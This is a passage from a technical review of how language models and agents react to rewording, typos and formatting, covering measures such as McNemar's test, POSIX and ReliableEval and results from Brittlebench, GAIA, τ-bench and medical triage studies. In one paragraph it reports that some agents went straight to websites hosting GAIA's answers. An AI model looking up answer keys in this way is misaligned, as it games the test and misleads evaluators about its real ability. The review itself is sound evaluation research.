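Run-to-run variation can be large. In creative tasks, it accounted for 10% to 34% of the variance in outputs, according to *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026). That range may not apply to customer service, where there are fewer good answers.

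*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) runs one wording ten times with the model's randomness on, then runs 30 wordings with it off. This design saves many runs, but it assumes that the one wording is typical and that the remaining randomness is negligible. The study also leaves run-to-run variation undefined if a model gives fewer than two valid answers, because otherwise a model that always refused to answer would appear perfectly stable.

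Rabanser and colleagues use a separate measure for consistency between runs. If p̂ is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task, its score on that task is (2p̂ − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. The airline agent that approves a refund on 3 of 5 attempts would get 0.04.

The number of runs a company needs depends on how unstable the system is. For data-science tasks, *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats each prompt about 100 times. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a rule for estimating average accuracy, based on a pilot with 100 items and ten runs of each. The tester chooses a number of runs, K, large enough that the average variance between runs, divided by K, is much smaller than the variance between items' average scores. For the randomly failing system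 above, those variances are 0.08 and 0.01. Dividing the variance between runs by eight would make it equal to the variance between items, and dividing it by 80 would make it a tenth as large. Beyond 80 runs, adding items would make more sense than adding runs.

### Worst-case accuracy falls as variants are added

Worst-case accuracy can fall but never rise as wordings are added, because an item the system gets wrong in one wording cannot be regained. If a system has probability p of answering each wording of an item correctly, and the outcomes are independent, the probability that it answers all k wordings correctly is pᵏ. At p = 0.99, this is 95% for five wordings, 82% for 20 and 37% for 100. If each new wording made System B fail 10 items it had not failed before, its worst-case accuracy would reach zero after ten wordings, even though its accuracy on each wording was 90%.

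In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested models on varied requests, each in its original wording and ten paraphrases. A judge estimated how likely each answer was to beat one from GPT-4 Turbo. Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29.2% across all the wordings, which is the expected score for a wording chosen at random. Its average fell to 9.4% when they counted only the lowest score for each request. Some of that drop may be due to chance, because the lowest of 11 noisy scores will usually be below average even if the wordings are equally good.

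The worst-prompt performance that Cao and colleagues measured is the lowest only among the wordings they tried. An untested wording could do worse, so the figure is an upper bound on true worst-case performance, although they describe it as a lower bound.

As with spread, the figure means little without the number of wordings. That number should be the same for every system and every item, because an item with ten paraphrases has more chances to fail than one with three. To check how much of the drop is due to chance, the company can run the original wording five times and count the items that succeed every time. The randomly failing system would get about 66 of 100 items right on all five attempts (50 + 50 × 0.8⁵), whether the attempts used five different wordings or repeated the same one.

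### Paired tests

Suppose System A gets 90% on clean messages, and the company then adds typos to all 100 of them. The score drops to 82%. To find out whether the typos caused this, the company should compare the results item by item:

| | Right with typos | Wrong with typos |
|---|---|---|
| **Right when clean** | 80 | 10 |
| **Wrong when clean** | 2 | 8 |

McNemar's test leaves out the 88 items whose result didn't change. The other 12 changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If typos made no difference overall, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of 12 tosses splitting 10 to 2 or more unevenly, in either direction, is 3.9%. By the usual 5% standard, this is evidence that the typos lowered accuracy.

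If the company treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of 100 messages, the corresponding chance would be about 10%, and the company might dismiss the drop as luck. The paired test is more sensitive because difficult items are equally difficult for both versions.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) also recommends pairing when comparing models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with accuracy near 50% would need to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to find the difference significant at the 5% level. Pairing reduces this to about 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging several runs of each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps so much because, as Wang finds, run-to-run variation is often the largest source of error left after pairing.

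McNemar's test detects only a change in overall accuracy. Two of System B's wordings would have ten flips in each direction, so the test would find no difference even though 20 items had changed. Treating the results from all five wordings as 500 independent items is also a mistake, because results for the same item tend to be related. If the company tests 20 harmless wordings separately, it should expect about one to appear harmful by chance.

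### Using the model's probabilities

A model can give the same answer to two wordings but be much less sure of it in one case. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, measure this with the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. For N wordings x₁ to x_N, with answers y₁ to y_N, their index is

ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) × |log(P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ))|

Here P(yⱼ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives answer yⱼ to wording xᵢ, and Lⱼ is the length of yⱼ in tokens. The index is zero if changing the wording never changes any answer's probability. The index for a test set is the average across its items.

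Suppose the model answers two wordings with the single token "cancel", with probability 0.9 for the first and 0.6 for the second. Both terms in the sum are |ln(0.6/0.9)| ≈ 0.41, and dividing their total by N(N − 1) = 2 gives an index of 0.41. Every measure based on final answers would give both wordings a perfect score, although the model is closer to changing its answer on the second.

POSIX also detects changes among wrong answers. On each of its ten failed items, System A might give the same wrong answer to every wording or a different one to each. Its accuracy would be the same either way, but its POSIX index would usually be higher if the answers changed.

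The index doesn't use the correct answers, so it can't show whether the changes matter to customers. "Sure, that's done" and "Your plan has ended" could produce a high score just because they use different words, as Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge. The tester also needs the probability of an answer that the model wrote for a different prompt, which many commercial services don't provide. And the size of the index is hard to interpret. On MMLU, Llama-3-8B scored 0.11 for paraphrases and 1.11 for different prompt templates. If the logarithms are natural, the probability per token typically changed by a factor of about 1.1 for paraphrases and 3 for templates, but neither score measures how many answers would change.

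### How many variants are enough?

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, propose a way to decide how many prompt variants to test. Let S be all the meaning-preserving versions of a prompt, and S′ a random sample of n of them. They call the evaluation reliable if

P(|μ(S′) − μ(S)| > ε) < δ

where μ is either the mean or the variance of the model's accuracy across prompts. They suggest ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, so the average from the sample should be within one percentage point of the true average at least 90% of the time.

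Since nobody can test every prompt in S, they estimate the required number as follows:

1. Run a reference model on N = 100 random versions of the prompt.
2. For each possible sample size n, take subsets of n prompts and record how far each subset's mean and variance are from those of all 100. Call this set of differences Δ(n).
3. Keep the differences between the 5th and 95th percentiles. This is the interval CI(Δ(n)).
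4. Choose the smallest n for which the largest remaining difference is no more than ε:

n* = min{n : ε ≥ max CI(Δ(n))}

The other models then need only n* random prompts each. Because the differences are unsigned, only the upper cutoff affects the result. About 5% of samples can exceed the limit, so the procedure is slightly stricter than the definition.

Lior and colleagues tried this with five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The number of prompts required depended on both the model and the benchmark. On MMLU, the variance of accuracy between prompts ranged from almost zero to 0.0031, which is a standard deviation of nearly 6 points. By the usual formula for a sample average, a tester would need roughly 3 prompts to get within one point 90% of the time if the variance were 0.0001, and roughly 84 if it were 0.0031.

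Running 100 prompts on a large model is expensive, so Lior and colleagues also tested whether a smaller model could be used to estimate how many prompts are needed. Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many as Llama-3.3-70B, so its number would have been enough for the larger model. However, the two models are closely related, and the same may not hold for other small models.

The method compares each subset with the same 100 prompts, so it cannot show that more than 100 are needed. The limit of 0.01 is also too loose for the variance. The largest reported variance is 0.0051, so even an estimate of zero would pass.

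The SimpleQA results are weak evidence about the effect of wording, because each prompt came with a new random set of 1,000 questions. Changing the questions would by itself produce a variance of about 0.0002, and four of the five models had total variances between 0.0001 and 0.0003.

ReliableEval also measures only overall accuracy. System B scores 90% on each wording, so the method would require only one. That is enough to estimate the average, but the company would never discover that half of the items fail in at least one wording.

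### Choosing a measure

The best measure depends on what the company needs to decide:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How often will customers get the right result? | Average accuracy, weighted by the input mix |
| Is one template or layout much worse than the others? | Spread, followed by a paired test on new items |
| Which requests can the system handle however customers word them? | Worst-case accuracy, with the number of wordings and a repeated-run control |
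| Will two customers with the same request get the same result? | Pairwise agreement |
| Are failures due to hard items, wording or chance? | Three-part variance split, with repeated runs |
| Did an update make the system worse on reworded messages? | Paired test of the old and new versions |
| Which of two systems loses a smaller share of its accuracy after rewording? | Accuracy ratio, with both failure rates |
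| Is the model less sure of its answer in some wordings? | POSIX, if the probabilities are available |
| How many prompt versions will give a stable average? | ReliableEval |

For the first question, System C would succeed 99.5% of the time if 1% of customers used the wording it handles badly, but only 70% of the time if 60% did.

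## How much models and agents vary in tests

Current models barely react to some changes in wording and lose many points to others. Brittlebench, the test suite that Romanou and colleagues built at Meta, makes the contrast easy to see because it applies 15 kinds of change to the same questions. They ran it on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. The questions came from six multiple-choice tests: MMLU, GPQA, TruthfulQA, ARC (school science), MathQA (math word problems) and LogiQA (logical reading). The changes fall into four groups:

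- **Word-level changes:** adding typos, deleting small words such as "of", splitting words, merging words, putting spaces around punctuation, and inserting runs of extra spaces.
- **Padding:** putting five quotation marks, spaces or new lines at each end of the text.
- **Additions:** giving the model a persona, appealing to its emotions, or adding an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrases:** having GPT-4o change the words, change the grammar, or rewrite the question freely.

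The typos are much more frequent than most people's. Each word has a 50% chance of getting one, so about eight of the 16 words in our customer's cancellation message would be misspelled, compared with two at MulTypo's lightest setting.

Some of the damage may also go beyond spelling. The LLM judge checked 2,400 questions altered by four of the word-level changes and found only 5 spoiled, by edits such as splitting "greater than" or deleting "of" from a quantity. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and the judge agreed with them 94% of the time. Because the judge almost never reported a problem, the other 6% suggests that, in the experts' view, about one variant in 17 had lost something important. If all of those questions became unanswerable, Claude Opus 4.5's score would fall by about 3 points, by the same calculation as for the damaged synonym questions.

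### What each change cost

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of the models lost, averaged over the six tests. A minus sign means the model improved.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 78.6% | 74.0% | 81.5% | 43.5% |
| Typos | 4.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Small words deleted | 4.6 | 8.3 | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
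| Spaces around punctuation | 0.2 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Quotation marks at each end | 1.9 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 21.6 |
| Persona added | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 14.8 |
| Worst of three paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | −1.8 |

Paraphrases barely affected Claude Opus 4.5. Typos affected it more, raising its error rate from 21.4% to 25.6%, an increase of about a fifth. The open-weight models showed the same pattern, losing at most 1.2 points with the worst paraphrase and 7 to 10 points with the worst word-level change.

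GPT-5 seems to be the exception, but its results are odd. All 12 changes outside the padding group lowered its score by at least 3.5 points. Adding spaces around punctuation lowered it by 3.7 points, but lowered no other model's score by more than 1.1. Padding lowered GPT-5's score by less than a point, and five quotation marks at each end had almost no effect. It is hard to see why the spaces would matter so much more than the quotation marks. Something besides the wording may have differed between the runs, such as the provider's software. Romanou and colleagues cannot rule this out because they ran each condition only once. If such a problem lowered GPT-5's score by about 3.6 points in all 12 cases, paraphrasing itself would account for about 2 points and typos for about 6.

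GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, a setting that many testers use to save money, so the result doesn't show how it behaves with more reasoning. The result also depends heavily on the choice of tests. When Romanou and colleagues repeatedly resampled the six tests at random, the plausible loss from the worst paraphrase ranged from 0.7 to 12.4 points for GPT-5, but only from 0 to 1.5 for Claude.

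Padding lowered the accuracy of the small open models more than that of the two commercial ones. Quotation marks at each end halved the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and lowered that of Qwen3-8B by 16.5 points, or by 27.3 when the prompt included worked examples. Few customers would type five quotation marks, but software that joins pieces of text could easily add them, so a company that runs a small open model should check what its software puts around the customer's message.

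The losses were largest when the model had to write code. Qwen3-32B solved 37.2% of the HumanEval programming problems in their original form and 0.9% after word-level changes. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 47.6% to 1.8%. Both models tended to copy the errors into their programs, producing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which cannot run. This is a real failure, but it is weak evidence about everyday typos. Splitting words is a much harsher change in code than in a sentence, because programming languages treat a split name as a different instruction.

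The math results are less trustworthy. On GSM8K, padding cut Qwen3-32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, while additions raised Llama-3.3-70B's from 53.8% to 65.6%. Both original scores are low for these models on school math. The grader may have missed correct answers in unexpected formats, as the rigid scoring that Hua and colleagues examined did. If so, the changes might have affected how the models formatted their answers more than how well they did the math.

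### Rankings and combined changes

Buyers comparing models care more about whether the best model stays the best than about the average loss. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open-weight models on each test before and after every change, and a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

A change in ranking can mean as little as two neighbouring models trading places. The correlation between the old and new rankings, which is 1 when they are identical, gives a better idea of the size of the change. Among six models, swapping one neighbouring pair gives a correlation of 0.94, and swapping all three pairs gives 0.83. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typos, 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for new lines. The last two are low enough that some models must have moved several places. Those two changes also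 hurt some open models far more than others. Some of the smaller reshuffles may be luck, because a few models already had nearly equal scores.

Real messages often have several problems at once, such as typos, casual wording and a badly pasted table. Romanou and colleagues tested pairs of changes on one model, Qwen3-8B, using MMLU. Most pairs lowered accuracy more than either change alone, and the worst lowered it by about 45%. The order of the two changes could also affect the result. Stronger models would probably lose less, because Qwen3-8B is unusually sensitive to padding, but adding up the losses from separate tests could still underestimate the effect of a message with several problems.

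The average losses also don't show how often results changed on individual questions. For the two commercial models, more than a quarter of the variation in results came from differences between versions of the same question. For most of the open models, the share was about half. At Claude's accuracy, a share of one quarter would mean that two randomly chosen versions of a question give different outcomes about 8% of the time. That figure covers all 15 changes, including the heavy typos, and includes some run-to-run variation, but it is still much larger than the 0.4 points that Claude lost to the worst paraphrase.

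### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 answer with and without reasoning first. They used the three most harmful word-level changes: typos, deleted small words and extra spaces.

| | Original questions | Changed questions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 92.0% | 89.2% | 2.8 points |
| With reasoning | 93.0% | 90.6% | 2.4 points |

These accuracies are higher than those in the earlier table partly because this analysis gave larger tests more weight and excluded replies from which the software couldn't extract an answer.

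Reasoning reduced the accuracy lost to changes in the input by 0.4 points. Romanou and colleagues describe this as weak protection against such changes, but even that may overstate the effect. Without reasoning, the changes raised the error rate from 8.0% to 10.8%. With reasoning, they raised it from 7.0% to 9.4%. Both are increases of about a third, so reasoning made Claude more accurate but not proportionally less sensitive to the changes.

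They also had GPT-5 grade the quality of Claude's reasoning on a 100-point scale. Changing the questions lowered the grade by 2 to 3 points, and answers with better grades were more often correct. They conclude that reasoning helps mainly when the change hasn't corrupted the reasoning. This is plausible, but the grader could see the correct answer, so it may have been more lenient toward reasoning that led there, despite instructions to ignore whether the model was right.

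### Agents: the same wording change on two kinds of task

An agent has more chances to go wrong than a model answering multiple-choice questions, because an early misreading can cause mistakes in many later steps. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks, from GPT-4 Turbo to models released in April and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require the agent to browse the web, read files or run code. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer played by a language model and changes records in a database. The agent passes if the database ends up in the right state. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

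GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task. Rabanser and colleagues call them paraphrases, but they asked for text that resembled real typing, with abbreviations, sentence fragments, missing articles and minor typos. One GAIA-style question asks for the latest census population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower. A reworded version begins, "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right?" and then asks for the population of Paris. This version is easier because it includes the answers to the first two steps. If many rewordings did the same, the results would overstate agents' robustness.

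The scores below are the accuracy ratio from the previous section, where 1 means no loss. They come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA and the related pages for Google's models and GPT-5.5. The scores for GPT-5.2 and the Claude models were matched to those names by inference from the models' other published results. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Model | GAIA accuracy | Score after rewording | Implied accuracy after rewording |
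|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.66 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.69 | 32% |
| GPT-5.2, without extra reasoning | 33.2% | 0.73 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.5% | 0.77 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.82 | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.86 | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.88 | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.91 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.3% | 0.96 | 70% |

Models clearly differed in their sensitivity to rewording. Claude Opus 4.5 was more accurate than GPT-5.5 on the original questions but probably less accurate on the reworded ones. The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models also kept a larger share of their correct answers after rewording than their predecessors did.

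The improvement at Google is less clear. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratio was 0.82 and Gemini 3.5 Flash's was 0.88, but rewording lowered each model's success rate by about 9.5 percentage points. The newer model's ratio is better because it started with a higher success rate. Rewording raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate from about 48% to 57%, an increase of a fifth, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 21% to 30%, an increase of nearly half.

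GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 for consistency between repeated runs on GAIA, which means that two attempts at the identical question had different outcomes at least a fifth of the time. Rewording caused a net loss of about 6 points and was not the main reason that results on individual questions varied.

Leaked answers to GAIA could also make agents seem more sensitive to wording than they are. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the public dashboard for the study, reports that some agents had gone straight to websites that hosted GAIA's answers. An agent may find the answer key by searching for a question's exact text but miss it when the question is reworded. The researchers blocked the common sites and removed the answers from a file that agents could open. If agents could still reach other copies, part of the drop in scores after rewording could come from no longer finding those answers.

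Changes to the format of data and tools did less harm on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues altered dates, capital letters and the layout of search results, and added stray words such as "please" to the question. Scores ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. Agents also coped well when a fifth of tool calls were made to fail with errors such as timeouts, though GPT-5.2's score fell to 0.62. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents tolerate broken tools better than casual wording, but an agent can see an error message when a tool fails and gets no such warning when it misreads a question.

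### What 26 tasks can show

On τ-bench, the format changes included renaming fields, such as "flight_number" to "flightNumber", and writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM. Three models have detailed published results:

| Model | Accuracy | Score after rewording | Score after format changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* | 79.5% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* | 60.3% | 0.87 | 0.89 |
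| Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* | 20.5% | 1.00 | 0.94 |

These numbers warrant caution. Rabanser and colleagues describe five runs and five rewordings per task, but the published accuracies are all multiples of 1/78, which fits three attempts at each of 26 tasks. If so, GPT-5.2 succeeded 47 times out of 78 with the original wording and 41 times with the rewordings.

Luck could explain much of that gap. GPT-5.2's consistency score implies that it both passed and failed 6 of the 26 tasks across repeated attempts with the same wording. With that much variation, the difference between two sets of 78 attempts would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 successes. A drop of six is less than two standard deviations, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The same is true of GPT-5.5's drop from 62 successes to 57 after the format changes. The τ-bench results therefore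 can't show whether rewording or reformatting does more harm.

Claude 3 Haiku's perfect score means even less. It succeeded only 16 times with the original wording, so it had few successes to lose.

Twenty-six tasks can reveal a severe weakness, such as an agent that succeeds half as often when customers write casually. They are too few to distinguish between two good agents, and they cover only a small part of what customers ask. Suppose that casual wording always made an agent fail at one kind of request, and that a thirtieth of the airline's requests were of this kind. A random selection of 26 tasks would have about a 41% chance of including none of them.

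### Patient messages

Medical advice is a harder case because a patient's tone can carry information. "I think my chest hurts a little" may describe a different situation from "my chest hurts", so a model that gives different advice may be responding sensibly.

*The Medium Is the Message*, a 2025 MIT study, tested older models on patient messages altered in nine ways, including typos, extra spaces and uncertain or dramatic language. After the changes, the models were 7% to 9% more likely to tell patients to manage their condition themselves. That is worrying if the patients needed care, but the comparison would be more informative if doctors had read the altered messages too.

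Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, added that comparison. They started with 1,954 cases from online medical questions, cancer-patient summaries, clinical scenarios and dermatology exams. They swapped the patient's gender or removed it, after excluding cases where gender mattered medically. For the online questions and the cancer cases, they also had GPT-4o make the patient sound more colorful or more uncertain. Five models then answered three yes-or-no questions about each version:

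1. Should the patient manage this at home?
2. Does the patient need to see someone in person?
3. Does the patient need a test, a scan or a referral?

Ten physicians answered the same questions for 671 of the cases, and none saw two versions of the same case. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians who had read the original version.

GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original cases (91.7% against 90.5%), but its accuracy fell by 10.1 points when the patient used colorful language. Qwen2.5-32B lost 15.9 points with the same change, and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost more than 12 points with every change. MedGemma-27B, a model built for medicine, had the lowest accuracy on the original cases but never lost more than 3.6 points. For GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, tone affected accuracy more than gender did.

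To deal with the possibility that the rewriting had changed the medical facts, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where the majority of physicians gave the same answer for both versions. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the four kinds of rewriting, in percentage points:

| | Manage at home | See someone | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
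| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |

The physicians look steady in this table mostly because the researchers kept only cases where the physicians' majority didn't change. The models' losses are more informative. DeepSeek-R1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B changed many recommendations that physicians would have left alone, while GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B changed far fewer.

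Even these cases may not be strictly equivalent, as Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge. A physician could still answer yes to whether a patient can stay at home, but with much less confidence. The results for tone are also based on a small share of the data, since physicians labelled only 223 of the online questions and cancer cases.

The mistakes models make seem to differ between the two medical studies. In the 2025 study, altered messages led to more advice to stay at home. In the 2026 study, models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and the altered messages often made this worse. Individual models also varied: when deciding whether patients could manage at home, Qwen2.5-32B recommended unnecessary care less often than several others but caused more harm by the study's measure after some of the changes. A clinic therefore can't assume that a model will err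 on the side of caution when a patient writes unclearly, or fix the problem by making every recommendation slightly less cautious.

The study gives good evidence that a model can match physicians on tidy cases and still be less steady than they are on untidy ones. Because all five models are now old, it doesn't give good evidence that current models do so.

### Why the results differ so much

Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 points on the worst paraphrase in Brittlebench and probably about 16 points on the rewordings of GAIA. Part of the difference is that GAIA's rewordings included typos and fragments, while Brittlebench's paraphrases were tidy. But typos in half of the words lowered the model's score on multiple-choice questions by only 4.3 points, so messy text alone is unlikely to explain a loss of 16 points.

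Differences between tasks probably explain much of the remaining variation. A multiple-choice question lists the possible answers, which can help a model recover from a slight misreading. On GAIA, an agent that misreads one phrase may search for the wrong thing and build every later step on what it finds. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench is more forgiving than GAIA because its airline tools allow only a few sensible actions.

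Agents aren't always fragile on long tasks, though. In RealSWE, coding agents did about as well on casual requests as on formal ones when both contained the same facts. They could check the code to see what the user meant, whereas a GAIA agent often has only the question. Our subscription company's agent is closer to the coding agents than to a GAIA agent only when it can see the customer's account.

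The drop in accuracy also depends on the type of change. Tidy paraphrases written by a model only slightly lowered the average accuracy of most of the recent models on multiple-choice tests. The synonym substitutions that Kostić and colleagues used lowered it more, but some of them made the question invalid. Heavy typos and deleted words lowered most models' accuracy by between 4 and 10 points.

The effect of reasoning varies. It made almost no difference to how much typos and stray spaces hurt Claude's performance, but it removed most of the sensitivity to rewriting in Jiang and Zhai's puzzles about people standing in line. This may be because reasoning helps a model work out that "Bob is behind Amy" and "Amy is in front of Bob" describe the same situation, but can't always restore a word that the user left out. Reasoning models aren't necessarily robust, either. DeepSeek-R1-32B was among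 the least steady models in the medical study.

The newest models in the Princeton study date from spring 2026, and Brittlebench's commercial models are older. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 kept a larger share of their GAIA successes than earlier models did, so later ones may do better. But a company shouldn't rely on a general trend, as Opus 4.7's results show. It averaged 0.90 for rewording across the two benchmarks and scored 0.96 on GAIA, so it must have scored only about 0.84 on the airline tasks, which are much closer to a customer-service agent's work.

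## Why wording and layout affect a model's answers

To answer a message, a language model first uses a tokenizer to split the text into tokens, then looks up a list of numbers for each one. Dozens of layers update those numbers, partly through attention, which lets each token draw information from earlier ones. Finally, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one.

A model's processing of two equivalent messages can diverge at the first step, if the messages contain different tokens, or later, if the layers process them differently. Even a small difference can change the answer when the decision is close. Suppose the subscription company's agent gives "cancel" a probability of 51% and "pause" 49%. A typo that moves two percentage points from "cancel" to "pause" changes the top choice, but if "cancel" had started at 95%, the same typo would not change it.

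Some researchers have looked inside small open models for where the processing of an altered prompt diverges from that of the original. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, compared the internal state of OLMo-2-7B at the end of a clean prompt with its state at the end of a version with typos. During training, the average difference shrank in the early and middle layers but grew in the final one. The final layer differs from the one before only by a rescaling step, so this growth may not mean much. In *Hallucination-R1*, paraphrased questions also diverged from the originals mainly in the later layers, where the model's preference moved from the right answer ("Greek") to a wrong one ("film" or "English"). But the method measures a preference between answers, which may form only in the later layers anyway.

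### How typos and spaces change the tokens

Most tokenizers learn their vocabulary by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighboring pair. Common words end up as one token and rare strings as several. "Cancel" is therefore probably one token, while the misspelling "cancle" may become two or three tokens that rarely appear together.

Spaces also affect tokenization. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *TokSuite* that many tokenizers have one token for "hello" and another for "hello" with a space in front. If someone omits the space in the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count"), the Llama 3.2 tokenizer splits it into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", and the second piece contains letters from both words.

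A typo changes both a word's spelling and its tokens. To isolate the effect of the tokens, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (*Broken Tokens?*, 2025) kept the text identical but split it differently, for example by feeding in "cat" as "c" and "at". They tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks. With random splits, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93% of its original performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 88% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73%. Splitting all the text into single characters lowered these figures to 91%, 79% and 62%.

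This is causal evidence that token boundaries alone can change answers. English may be the language least affected. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) ran a similar test in 27 languages, and Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 24% of its performance, about twice its loss in the English study. The two studies used different tasks, but English was also among the more stable languages in Ghosh and Jyothi's results.

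Typos do more damage than new token boundaries can explain. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one character in 10% of the words in GSM8K math problems. Llama-3.1-8B kept 74% of its accuracy when they replaced characters with neighbors on the keyboard, and 60% when they swapped adjacent characters. In the English study by Zheng and colleagues, the same model kept about 80% of its GSM8K accuracy even with every word split into single characters.

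Part of the reason is that these typos, unlike MulTypo's, could alter digits and so change the right answer. Among problems the models had solved without typos, swapped characters led to a wrong answer 77% of the time when they affected a number and 33% when they didn't. So some of the loss comes from changed questions, but the loss is still large when the numbers are intact.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that broken-up tokens are the main cause. One of their controls compares typos with harmless padding that adds as many tokens. Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.2% with the padding, 64.2% with wrong-key typos and 68.2% with swapped characters. The two-point drop from padding to wrong-key typos could be chance on 500 problems, and the model scored higher with swapped characters than with padding, the opposite of what we would expect if broken-up tokens were the main cause. It is also unclear why typos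 did so little harm here, when the same rate of typos lowered the same model's score by 18 to 28 points in the main test.

In interventions inside the models, restoring the attention pattern from the clean prompt but leaving the misspelled tokens in place usually lowered accuracy further. Restoring both the attention pattern and the original tokens' numbers recovered between 45% and 71% of the loss in three of the four models. This suggests that models use the misspelled tokens to work out the intended word, and that telling a model to ignore them would reduce accuracy.

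Typos, split words and stray spaces should lower accuracy if the problem is how text is split into tokens, while correctly spelled paraphrases shouldn't. Speech-recognition errors should also do little harm, because they consist of ordinary words. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B did lose little accuracy, scoring 95% on clean math problems and 93% to 94% when words were replaced with others that sound the same. But scanning errors broke words into more fragments than typos did, and accuracy was still 91% to 93%, so the number of fragments doesn't determine how much accuracy falls.

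A model's tokenizer also affects how well it handles altered text. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 small models that were identical except for their tokenizers. English spelling errors reduced the accuracy of the model that reads single bytes by 4%, and that of the worst-affected model by 18%. The benchmark has only 40 basic questions in each language, so these figures are rough.

The company's own template can cause a related problem if it ends with a stray space, as many prompts in software do. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) explains that no token can cross the boundary between a prompt and its continuation. If the prompt ends with "Action:" and a space, the model can't use its usual token for "cancel", which includes the space before the word. This matters most when the model directly continues the company's text.

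Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, a 2026 reasoning model, four tests of 100 questions each. Wrong-key typos in 10% of the words lowered its average score by 9.3 points with reasoning turned off and by 14.7 points with high reasoning effort. There is too little data to be confident that reasoning made the drop larger, but there is no sign that it helped. Because they couldn't inspect the model's internals, they could show that it was sensitive to typos, but not that the change in tokens was the cause.

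### Sentence patterns that stand in for a subject

A model can also learn to associate a grammatical pattern with a subject. If nearly all the geography questions in its training data share a pattern, that pattern becomes a clue to the answer. In an example from *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025), a model correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" but gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same sequence of parts of speech.

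To test whether training can create such a shortcut, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on about 21,600 factual statements. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern, and the patterns contained no hint of the subject. They then asked for the facts in the usual pattern, in reworded versions, and in a pattern that belonged to a different subject. The table shows the share of correct completions:

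| | 1B model | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pattern | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Usual pattern, with synonyms | 91% | 91% | 93% |
| Usual pattern, with antonyms | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Usual pattern, with random words | 24% | 22% | 13% |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 53% | 75% | 84% |
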